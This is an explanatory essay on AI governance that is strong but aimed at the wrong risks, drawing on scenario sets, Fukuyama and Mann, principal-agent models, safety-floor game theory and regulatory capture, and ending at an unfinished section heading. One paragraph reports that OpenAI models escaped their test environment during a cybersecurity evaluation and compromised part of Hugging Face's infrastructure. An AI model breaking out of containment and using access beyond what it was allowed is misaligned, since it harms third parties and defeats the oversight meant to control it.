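# Strong but misdirected AI governance

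## What a governance-strength scale measures and leaves out

AI governance is the body of laws, agencies, standards and international agreements through which states steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it is over whether governments have enough rules, inspectors and power over the companies that build AI systems. Governance can also be strong but misdirected, when a state has the staff, money and legal powers to make AI developers and users comply but uses these resources on the wrong risks. Its rules may shield the leading companies from competitors, or produce audit files that make no system safer. Its regulator may hold back medical uses that would have saved lives, or its government may use AI law to police political speech. None of these problems comes from lax enforcement, and stricter enforcement can make them worse.

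Whether governance targets the wrong risks is a matter of judgement. An agency that spends its budget tackling biased hiring software may seem well directed to someone who puts discrimination first, but not to someone who worries most about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or a loss of human control, whether through misuse of AI or through AI systems themselves. Critics also object to how governments and think tanks use scenarios to prepare for AI. A set of scenarios that rates governance only from weak to strong leaves out futures in which governance is strong and harmful.

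### Scenarios and axes

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how a given policy would fare in each, without trying to predict which one will happen. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies the method to AI, recommends it as a complement to forecasting, which has done poorly in this field. For instance, after months of debate, subject experts and practised forecasters still disagreed in their estimates of AI risk.

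The planner starts with a short list of factors that are both important and uncertain. For each factor, the planner names two extremes, and the line between them is a scenario axis. For example, the speed of technical progress might range from stalled to explosive, and control of the technology from one dominant company to many rivals. Crossing those two axes gives a grid of four futures. A proposal to tighten competition law will look wise in some of them and pointless in others.

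Crossing the factors matters because they interact. Convergence Analysis describes someone who prefers human-level AI in twenty years to five, and an easy alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to a hard one. Yet if alignment is easy, getting AI in five years could be the better outcome. By the same logic, an axis from weak to strong governance works well only if strength has roughly the same effect whatever the state uses it for.

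### Capacity and aim

Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and enforcement that let a state make AI developers and users comply. Governance aim is the risks and purposes that officials actually direct that capacity toward, regardless of the goal stated in the statute. Capacity can be strong or weak, and aim can be sound or misdirected, which gives four combinations.

| | Aim on target | Aim off target |
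|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Companies comply, and the risks judged most important fall | Strong but misdirected governance: companies comply, and those risks persist or grow |
| **Low capacity** | A good law that few obey | A bad law that few obey |

Strong but misdirected governance is easy to confuse with a good law that nobody enforces, because the feared harm continues under both. If the regulator's budget doubled and it inspected twice as many companies, the harm would fall under the good law. But it would stay the same or rise under misdirected governance, because more companies would put more effort into the wrong thing.

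In political science, *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) draws a similar distinction between the quality of governance and its ends. It defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. Officials can carry out politicians' wishes well or badly, whatever those wishes are, so on this definition an authoritarian regime may govern well and a democracy may govern badly. Fukuyama proposed judging bureaucracies by their capacity, which covers resources and professional training, and by their autonomy, the freedom politicians give them in carrying out a broad mandate. He rejected measures of final output, such as school test scores, because families and friends affect those as much as ministries do.

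Fukuyama acknowledged an objection to this separation, which he credited to the political scientist Bo Rothstein. Hardly anyone would call a state better governed because its concentration camp guards are efficient instead of bribable. Fukuyama answered that nearly all governments want education, health and public safety, and that one can set aside the question of ends for such goods. This answer does not apply well to AI, because almost everyone wants AI to be safe but people disagree about which dangers that includes, and a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

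His account of autonomy also suggests how a capable agency can become misdirected. An agency with too little autonomy has to follow conflicting mandates. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could become profitable and efficient if Congress did not require it to serve thinly used rural routes. An agency with too much autonomy starts to choose its own goals. The military services of Germany and Japan before the world wars are among the best historical examples of strong but misdirected institutions. They were excellent and highly autonomous, and they took over the making of foreign policy from the political authorities.

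The sociologist Mann (1984) had earlier separated two meanings of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Roman emperor had a great deal of despotic power but little infrastructural power. He could order an execution on a whim, but only if the victim was within reach. A modern democracy has the opposite profile. It can tax wages at source and retrieve extensive information about every resident, but its leaders cannot simply expropriate their opponents.

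Mann calls a state with low despotic and high infrastructural power "bureaucratic". Such a state has high organisational capacity but cannot set its own goals. Outside groups set them, and the state enforces their decisions. Its capacity does not determine whose goals it serves. This is the important case for AI because it describes most of the countries now writing AI law.

Neither Mann nor Fukuyama offers a separate measure of a state's aims. Mann's despotic power concerns who decides, and Fukuyama's autonomy concerns how tightly politicians control the bureaucracy. Fukuyama's *State-Building* (2004) comes a little closer by separating the scope of a state's activities from the strength of its institutions, but scope is only the number of functions a state takes on, whether or not they are the right ones. All three schemes show that one can know how much a state is able to do and still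 know little about what it will do.

### What published scenario sets contain

The UK Government Office for Science, the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, built a first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. The team picked five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and defined two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

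The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates that work. Its six axes, each with a five-point scale, are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It deliberately leaves out action by the UK government, as the first set did. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) called this approach "policy off". This makes sense because civil servants use the scenarios to test policies, and they cannot test a policy on a future that already contains one.

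That reason applies only to British policy. The global cooperation axis covers what other governments do. It ranges from fragmentation and conflict, driven by rivalry over powerful and militarised AI, to a world where nations still compete but agree on shared governance standards. Agreement therefore counts as the favourable outcome, and the content of the standards does not affect the score. States could agree on a standard that addressed a minor risk, or one that suited their largest companies, and still score a five.

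The scenarios leave little room for strong governance to go wrong. In the first set, no scenario scored above three out of five on cooperation. The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, allies align on safety standards that mostly work. The Government Office for Science's doubt about the standards concerns capacity, because compliance remains hard to confirm. Where legal constraints cause trouble, they do so by slowing adoption. In the Slow Burn scenario, legal liability is one of several reasons organisations limit AI's access and autonomy, and public opposition deters some uses in healthcare and education.

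*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses different axes. It sorts five scenarios, each with two endings, by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Nine yes-or-no parameters, narrowed down from 25, underlie these axes. One, which deals directly with governance, is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have adopted a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. The rationale given is that such a treaty would prevent reckless acceleration and make development safer, but a treaty with a badly chosen threshold would also count as a yes.

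The stories cast more doubt on strong governance than the parameter does. In "Big AI", a wave of deepfakes turns Washington against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Executives of the leading companies privately press for restrictions, and critics accuse them of regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by special interests at the public's expense. In one ending, the president in effect bars cloud providers from hosting training runs for open-weight models that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The threat of tighter chip export controls secures compliance abroad. By late 2028 most open alternatives are gone, and the American firms still operating in Europe have leverage over the EU because they can threaten to leave.

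The "Diplomacy" scenario contains an even closer match, in which a safety-minded company warns that humanity could lose control of a powerful system during training. It asks governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those kept for internal use. The US and China instead agree to restrict public release and tighten data-centre security, leaving internal development alone. Each side can verify the agreement, and it keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but it does nothing about loss of control in training. In the scenario's more cheerful ending, inspectors enforce a worldwide licensing treaty, and medicine and the economy flourish, but many people worry about the power of the few licensed firms.

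These plots show that people do write such futures. But the futures appear only as developments in the story, so a policymaker who worked from the parameters alone would never see them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, came closest to putting purposes on the axes. Foresight scenarios structured its Global Strategy Group's meeting on the futures of global AI governance on 15 and 16 October 2024 (OECD, 2024), and scenarios from an expert group on AI futures were a key input (OECD, 2025). The OECD derived four scenarios mainly from a grid with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. In one corner, the world's governance system achieves both goals, in another it achieves neither, and in the remaining two it pursues one at the other's expense.

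This partly answers the complaint. The grid has a separate corner for a regime that secures safety by shutting poorer countries out of the technology, and the OECD labels it suboptimal. But safety is a single axis, so a system can still place well on it if it guards diligently against a lesser danger and ignores a greater one. And a low position could mean either that the system gave the goal little priority or that it tried and lacked the means.

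Other sets of scenarios divide the future differently. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) distinguishes its four classes by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of mechanisms for governing AI models once they are in use, sorts its scenarios by who governs, from domestic regulators to industry itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives each future four separate ratings, for loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of a bad state of affairs. It rates building an "off switch" and halting AI development low on the first three risks and middling on lock-in. It rates a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage low on misuse and high on war. Separate ratings can show that a regime reduces one danger while increasing another, but they measure results, not what the regulators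 were trying to do.

The charge that scenario work neglects misdirected governance is therefore true of the axes but not of the stories. None of these sets treats capacity and aim as separate uncertainties, and scoring governance by whether an agreement exists, as two of them do, implies that more governance is better. However, misaimed rules appear in the Centre for Future Generations' narratives, the OECD grid covers one important kind of imbalance, and the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has published short stories about regulation gone wrong. A handful of sets cannot show what the whole scenario literature lacks, and a set with a proper aim axis may well exist.

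Numerical rankings of countries are open to the same criticism. Fukuyama, again following Rothstein, noted that the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators embed policy preferences, including one for more regulation over less. He also doubted that a single national figure means much. In 2010 the indicators put China in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness, an average over ministries and local authorities that differ enormously in quality. An index of AI governance that counted statutes, agencies and national strategies would have both problems, and a country could raise its score by banning harmless uses of AI.

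### A worked example

The cost of a single scale is easiest to see in numbers. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose that weak governance carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Strong governance comes in two versions. With a probability of 70% it is well aimed, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%. With a probability of 30% it is misaimed, and the chance rises to 20%, perhaps because compliance work has drained the companies' safety teams. The average for strong governance is

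0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% = 3.5% + 6% = 9.5%.

A planner who considers only governance strength would compare a 15% risk under weak governance with 9.5% under strong governance and recommend strong governance. On these figures, that is the right choice if the planner must choose without knowing whether governance will be misdirected, because strong governance is more dangerous on average only if the probability of misdirection exceeds two-thirds. But misdirected strong governance accounts for 6 of the 9.5 percentage points, even though it is less likely than well-directed strong governance, and a country that ends up with it would have been safer with weak governance.

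The concealment starts to cost something once the planner has further decisions to make, as the table shows.

| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Weak governance | 15% |
| Strong governance, 30% likely to be misaimed | 9.5% |
| Strong governance, 10% likely to be misaimed | 6.5% |
| Strong governance; officials notice misdirection in time and fall back on weak rules | 8% |
| Strong governance; officials notice misdirection in time and correct the aim | 5% |

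Raising the chance of a good aim from 70% to 90% cuts risk by three percentage points without adding inspectors. Reliable early indicators of drift would cut it by 1.5 to 4.5 points, depending on whether officials can redirect the regulator or only stand it down. Someone who knows only the 9.5% figure has no reason to look for either improvement.

The example shows that a hidden branch is possible, but with different numbers it would be harmless. If misaimed governance carried a 12% risk, strong governance would be better than weak governance in both branches, and the single axis would rank the two correctly. No scenario grid can settle the empirical question of whether misaimed governance is actually worse than weak governance or only less good than it could be.

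### When a second axis earns its place

Scenario writers can reasonably reply that adding an axis for aim would produce too many scenarios. Each two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations. The British team's five axes gave 32, the sixth makes 64, and a seventh for aim would make 128. The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters already give 512. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at around four to six parameters. It cites a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible scenarios, from which they extracted four using expert surveys and computation. Ministry officials will not read 128 scenarios, so an axis for aim would have to replace one that planners also need, such as capability or access.

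Aim is also awkward to measure on a scale. Calling governance "well aimed" presupposes a ranking of risks, and a government office that writes for every department can hardly impose one. The OECD avoided this problem by using two axes, each measuring how far the system pursues a particular purpose, so that readers can supply their own ranking.

An axis can apply to only some of the scenarios, which limits the number of combinations. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) defines six axes and applies only three to each class of crisis. The axis for whether a human approves the decisive action, for instance, applies to its cyber scenarios but not to its biological ones. Planners could likewise ignore aim where governance is weak, because a bad law that few obey does little damage, and split only the futures where governance is strong. The British set would then grow from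 five scenarios to six, with Augmented Growth written twice, once with shared standards that address the main dangers and once with equally well-enforced standards that do not.

The Centre for Future Generations selected its parameters using two tests that are also a fair guide to when aim should be separated from strength. The first is decision relevance, which means that a change in the parameter should alter a major choice. The second is causal independence, which means that the parameter should not simply follow from those already in the set. Aim passes the first test whenever misdirection could make added capacity harmful instead of helpful. It passes the second less clearly. Mann's bureaucratic state shows that strength does not determine purpose, but lobbyists have more to gain from influencing a powerful regulator, so capacity may itself affect aim.

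The British team made a similar split in 2026, when it removed labour displacement from the adoption axis to keep how widely people use AI separate from how that use affects jobs. The same reasoning supports measuring how much governance there is separately from what it does. A department forecasting electricity demand from data centres can manage without this distinction, but one deciding whether to give an AI regulator more inspectors and heavier fines needs it, because the value of both depends on what the inspectors look for.

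## The case that stronger regulation makes AI safer, and its limits

Many advocates of AI regulation assume stronger rules make AI safer. They argue that competing companies spend too little on safety, that heavy regulation has worked in aviation, and that governments learn something even from a flawed law. Critics reply that companies meet new rules partly by taking effort away from other safety work, which may have mattered more. In models of a worker with several tasks and of two companies that build one product together, a rule's effect on safety depends on what people would have done without it.

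### Why strength looks like safety

A company that spends another three months testing a model pays for the tests and may lose customers to rivals that release sooner. Many of the people an accident would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders of the company, so its profits do not reflect the full value of the testing. Buyers may not reward caution either. A binding rule helps by imposing the same duty on every competitor.

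Governments are also tempted to dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that this would make a country secure, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation.

These arguments give good reason to think that unregulated companies do too little safety work, but they do not show which work the companies neglect. A rule that made every company spend heavily on a trivial hazard would put competitors on an equal footing just as well.

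Supporters also argue that imperfect rules are a worthwhile start. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and asks what lighter rules could do in the meantime. By "weak" he means rules that demand little, even if a state enforces them fully. He thinks mandatory safety tests have only a small chance of catching a catastrophic flaw, and most of the benefits he lists come from information. A government that monitors developers and hardware learns who could build advanced AI, which it would need to know to enforce a ban. Alarming behaviour is more likely to come to light if companies must publish test results and cannot punish whistleblowers. A standards body can help work out which later rules would be useful.

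Dickens is less sure that small laws lead to bigger ones. The most rigorous evidence he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. Its results were mixed. Politicians may instead decide they have regulated enough. He still concludes that weak regulations are good and strong ones much better.

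In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. As its title suggests, the article expresses doubt that the law requires such reports. Information of this kind reduces catastrophic risk only if officials can later use an agency's powers to reduce it.

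### Four stories about regulation gone wrong

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn (2023) uses four short stories to argue against the claim that stronger regulation makes AI safer. 1a3orn presents the stories as archetypes, some mutually exclusive, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy AI regulation passes.

In the first story, Alice works on a company's alignment and safety team. The company's new model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising faces with tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. A fictional regulator, the AI and ML Safety Administration, refuses to approve the model until she fixes this. Alice thinks the flaw hardly matters. She wants to keep studying capabilities that the standard checks may have missed, because Congress passed the rules before an important technical discovery and everyone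 knows they are out of date. Her manager threatens to fire her if she works on anything but the approval. 1a3orn expects real misdirection of this sort to be far more widespread and only moderately better hidden, and points to institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects.

Alice stops looking for the danger that worries her most because her company is obeying an active regulator. But it is unclear from the story whether the law made things worse. Alice has already spent two months on her concern and a colleague has spent one, and neither has found anything dangerous. Her manager's boss lost patience weeks ago. If the company hadn't needed approval, it might have released the model earlier.

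In the second story, a small group asks for computing power to run a harmless interpretability experiment, which would study how a model works internally. The agency refuses, although it approves huge requests from the leading laboratories and defence contractors. Its forms suit those applicants, and its officials probably see them as national assets. A character explains that the coalition behind the agency had incompatible aims, so nobody should expect the agency to pursue the purpose in its founding law.

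1a3orn compares this with American environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act, as officials enforce it, has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable ones. A law meant to protect the environment can therefore put the heavier burden on cleaner energy. The example shows how strong regulation can be misdirected, but not that the environment would be better off without any review.

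In the third story, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens Americans, and the US shuts down its AI laboratories. Research moves to countries such as India, China and Australia. One to four years later, AI is as advanced as before, but more of the work takes place where researchers care less about safety. The US enforces the shutdown strictly, but the policy fails because it does not apply abroad. 1a3orn does not think events are likely to follow this exact course.

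In the fourth, Congress requires a licence for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This eliminates the useful open models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies. Three of these companies come to dominate manufacturing and dictate policy to the government. The law works as written, and it makes power more concentrated.

One reader replied that the first two stories, and perhaps the fourth, are partly true of aircraft manufacturing, but guessed that flying is still safer with substantial regulation than it would be without. Aviation did become much safer over decades of strict oversight, but engines, navigation and training improved in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from regulation. The reply still exposes a gap in 1a3orn's case, because regulation can waste a good deal of safety effort and leave people safer overall.

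1a3orn answered that AI is different because people disagree far more about what is safe. Some expect language models to level off and become a harmless platform for research, while others expect AI to kill everyone. A law passed during such a dispute may entrench the views of whoever happens to win, or ideas that everyone abandons within two years.

This is a good reason to expect AI law to target the wrong dangers more often than aviation law does, but it applies more strongly to some AI risks than to others. Investigators learn from air crashes which dangers the rules missed, and AI regulators can learn in the same way from break-ins by AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face. They can't improve rules against human extinction this way, because nobody would be left to revise the rules after they failed.

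### Whether governments have better incentives than companies

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubted that governments were suited to making AI safer. A reader objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies are better than governments at taking future costs into account. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician in a final term has nothing comparable to sell. Tabarrok granted that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but asked whether anyone can rely on government to improve them. The reader thought the argument proved too much, because if politicians followed only their own interests, democracy would be pointless for every purpose.

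The farm comparison also fits catastrophes poorly. A buyer pays less for a farm with ruined soil because the buyer would bear the loss. An AI company's share price reflects the losses its owners would bear, and they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Damage of a hundred times the company's value would lower the price no further than damage equal to it. Share prices therefore give a company reason to protect its own future, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that mostly harms others.

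Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, complained in the same discussion that Tabarrok had not engaged with the advocates' main argument. He wrote that the advocates know regulation often misfires, but they think having no rules on human-level AI would be even more dangerous.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that these advocates had not thought much about how regulatory capture might undermine efforts to reduce the risk. He also objected to the form of Kokotajlo's argument, borrowing the researcher Scott Garrabrant's point that people who think everything is doomed should try not to break anything. On this view, their best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case a drastic step could ruin a future that would have gone well. Ngo thought the regulation that the most pessimistic people wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, through totalitarianism or because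 governments would handle alignment worse than companies.

A commenter named Orpheus16 disagreed with Ngo about the advocates, saying that nearly all the AI policy people they spoke to regularly had considered how regulation and capture could do net harm, at least enough to name the easy examples. Ngo replied that thinking "very much" about the subject meant writing papers, blog posts or talks on it, and that he had seen little of that. Kokotajlo remembered raising capture with Ngo many times over two years. He believed he had called it the most likely scenario, and said it had made him question whether their work was helping.

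Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but may still be right for a patient who would otherwise die. At a minimum, he proposed that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and justify their safety claims in writing. He found a general pause on advanced AI appealing partly because companies would have more trouble capturing a simple rule than a nuanced one. He and Ngo both worried about badly aimed rules, and disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI development would be without regulation.

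### How measured work displaces unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a mathematical model of the general problem Alice faces. An agent does several jobs for a principal, who can measure performance in only some of them. Because the agent has limited time and attention, effort on one job makes effort on the others harder.

One of their examples is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to teach the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and say that a fixed salary would be better. Suppose the school can measure the teaching of basic skills without error but cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of measured work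 is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly the cost to the teacher of further effort on thinking rises as she does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much that cost rises when she puts more effort into basic skills. If basic skills were her only task, the bonus would equal B₁. The subtracted term grows when the unmeasured work is more valuable or the tasks compete more strongly. If it exceeds B₁, the school should discourage work on basic skills, even though that work is useful and can be measured perfectly.

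Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a starker result for a home contractor. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without those. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. If the contractor did nothing without extra pay, the owner would have no reason to withhold the bonus.

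In AI regulation, the company is the agent, and fines or refused licences replace the bonus. A safety team that would do good work without being told to is like the contractor who takes pride in the job, and strong pressure to pass an audit can divert the team from that work. The loss is small at a company that would otherwise do almost no safety work.

The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If practice in basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁. An AI company that builds testing tools for an audit might likewise find it easier to look for other faults. Determining which effect is stronger would require evidence from real audits.

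Companies can also reduce the conflict by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company could hire compliance staff for the audit and leave Alice to her research, as long as it didn't cut the research team to pay for them.

### How the same rule can help one company and harm another

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let m be a company's effort on safety work that the regulator audits, and u its effort on work that the regulator does not audit. Suppose that

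safety = √m + 3√u.

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and the 3 makes unaudited work more productive. A careful company with 10 units of effort does best with m = 1 and u = 9, which gives a safety score of 10. A careless company uses only 2.5 units, divides them in the same proportion and scores 5. The regulator then requires m = 9.

| Company | Audited effort (m) | Unaudited effort (u) | Safety |
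|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no rule | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Careful, with the rule and the same budget | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Careful, with the rule and 13 units | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Careless, no rule | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Careless, with the rule, keeping some other work | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Careless, with the rule, dropping all other work | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The careful company complies and becomes less safe. Raising its budget by 30% does not make up the loss, and it would need about 14.4 units to return to its old score. More inspectors would not help, because the company already complies fully.

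The careless company's score rises from 5 to 6 if it quadruples its budget to 10 units and keeps one for unaudited work. If it meets the audit but drops all unaudited work, its score falls to 3. The rule improves its score only if it keeps at least 0.44 units of unaudited work.

Without the rule, a company that divides E units in the best way scores √(10E). A company that ends up at m = 9 and u = 1 under the rule scores 6, so the rule helps it only if it would otherwise have spent fewer than 3.6 units. In an industry with one careful company, whose score falls from 10 to 6, and several careless ones, whose scores rise from 5 to 6, the average rises only if there are more than four careless companies. But the average may be the wrong measure. If any company could cause a catastrophe, the rise in the lowest score may matter more. If only the careful company builds models capable of causing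 one, the fall in its score matters most.

### When a rule targets the wrong company

Rules can also shift effort from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game in which the creator of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into software for doctors' notes, act in a fixed order.

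1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the creator, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The creator decides how safe to make the model, or drops out.
4. The specialist receives the model and decides how much safety to add, or drops out. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

Each company wants the highest profit, and the creator can predict the specialist's response. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Let s₀ be the safety of the creator's model and s₁ the safety of the finished product. With an equal split of revenue and every other coefficient set to one, the profits are

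creator: ½s₁ − s₀²

specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)².

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, so it reaches 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the floor that Laufer and colleagues use in their proof. The creator can then cut its own safety work to zero, because the specialist will do all of it to stay in business. The specialist's profit drops to 0.0049, which is still above zero, and the creator's rises to 0.245. Both companies obey the law, but the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

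On these figures, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the creator earns more by investing as before. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the creator stops investing and the product's safety falls to the level of the floor, so a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, even though it applies only to the specialist.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some floor backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both receive a share. The floor must apply to the specialist and lie below the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. The range of harmful floors widens as the creator's share of revenue grows. These floors are "weak" in the sense that they demand little. The regulator in the model enforces them perfectly, so it has high capacity but directs it poorly.

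Safety floors on both companies can work much better. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than either made with no rule. A verbal agreement would fail because the specialist moves last and would profit by adding less than it promised, whereas a law makes its promise credible. This supports the claim that unregulated companies do too little for safety, and it suggests an innocent reason why some of them ask for regulation.

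The study attracted wider attention when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) reported it the next day under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is too broad, since the harm arises only when a low minimum standard applies to the specialist and the creator responds by reducing effort.

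Legal scholars often start by looking for the right company to regulate. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the precise harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer argues that looking for a single best-placed actor is the wrong approach. If the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on large suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks. The two views are compatible if regulators also consider how everyone else will respond. The EU's AI Act already places duties on both model providers and companies that build applications, so it does not match the worst case in Laufer's model.

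None of this measures how often real rules backfire. Laufer notes that the model does not assess any existing law or help choose between audits, taxes and liability. The team solved 49,686 versions of a game that includes performance as well as safety, but they varied the floors and revenue shares and did not use real companies' costs. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that the regulator can see, so it cannot represent an agency that guards against discrimination but overlooks loss of control. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for unmeasured work, but its principal knows what that work is worth, whereas AI regulators disagree about its value.

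To apply either model, a regulator would need to know how much safety work companies would do if left alone, and careless companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The disclosure rules that Kokotajlo and Dickens favour would provide some of this information, and describing safety work burdens a company far less than redirecting it.

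## The view that AI rules protect the leading companies

Leading AI companies have at times asked governments to regulate them. They may want a safer industry and need a law to hold their competitors to the same standard. They may also expect the law to hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Critics who suspect the second motive argue that licensing and testing requirements protect the leading companies from competition, and that strict enforcement protects them further.

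### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it mainly serves them. In his account, industries demand regulation, and politicians supply it for votes and money in return. The state can subsidize an industry, fix its prices and keep newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start up since the board's creation in 1938.

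The public rarely stops such deals because each person loses too little to fight them. If a rule is worth $100 million a year to one company and costs each of 200 million people a dollar, the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will write a letter opposing it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology law, which he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape. He would leave most AI harms to the courts, under the general law of injury, fraud and contract. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, so they would be little use against a catastrophe.

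R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, draws on the "bootlegger and Baptist" theory. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds against Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. They can be sincere and right about the danger, and still supply the arguments for a law that the largest companies then shape to their advantage.

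Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the paper, attributes this to the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), greater concentration could increase lobbying and capture, which are already substantial, and capture would weaken the policies meant to counter concentration. These arguments give reasons to expect capture but don't establish how often it happens.

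### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large mechanised mines had agreed to high union wages to ruin mines that relied on manual labour. The large mines would pay the higher wages too, but they employed far fewer people per ton of coal.

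Compliance can work in the same way. In an invented example, every company in a market sells AI software for $100 a year per subscription and spends $80 serving each customer, which leaves $20. A new law requires documents and tests that cost each company $2 million a year, whatever its size.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 60,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Profit before the law | $1.2 million | $100 million |
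| Compliance cost per subscription | $33.33 | $0.40 |
| Profit after the law, with the same customers | −$0.8 million | $98 million |

A company now needs 100,000 subscriptions to break even. If there are 20 small companies and all of them close, 1.2 million customers have to find another supplier. The large company recovers its costs if it wins one in twelve of those customers. If it wins half, its profit rises to $110 million without raising its price.

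The result depends on the cost being fixed. If the law instead cost $2 per subscription, the small company would keep $1.08 million and stay in business, while the large company's profit would fall to $90 million. The large company would then have good reason to oppose the law.

Some competitors cannot meet certain duties however much they spend. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, because users run the models on their own machines. These developers also cannot guarantee that a model's safeguards will stay in place. A law that required both would drive them out of the market, however large they were. Such a law might still be justified if open models were dangerous enough. Ball thought that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added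 risks in 2025, but that this could change.

### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

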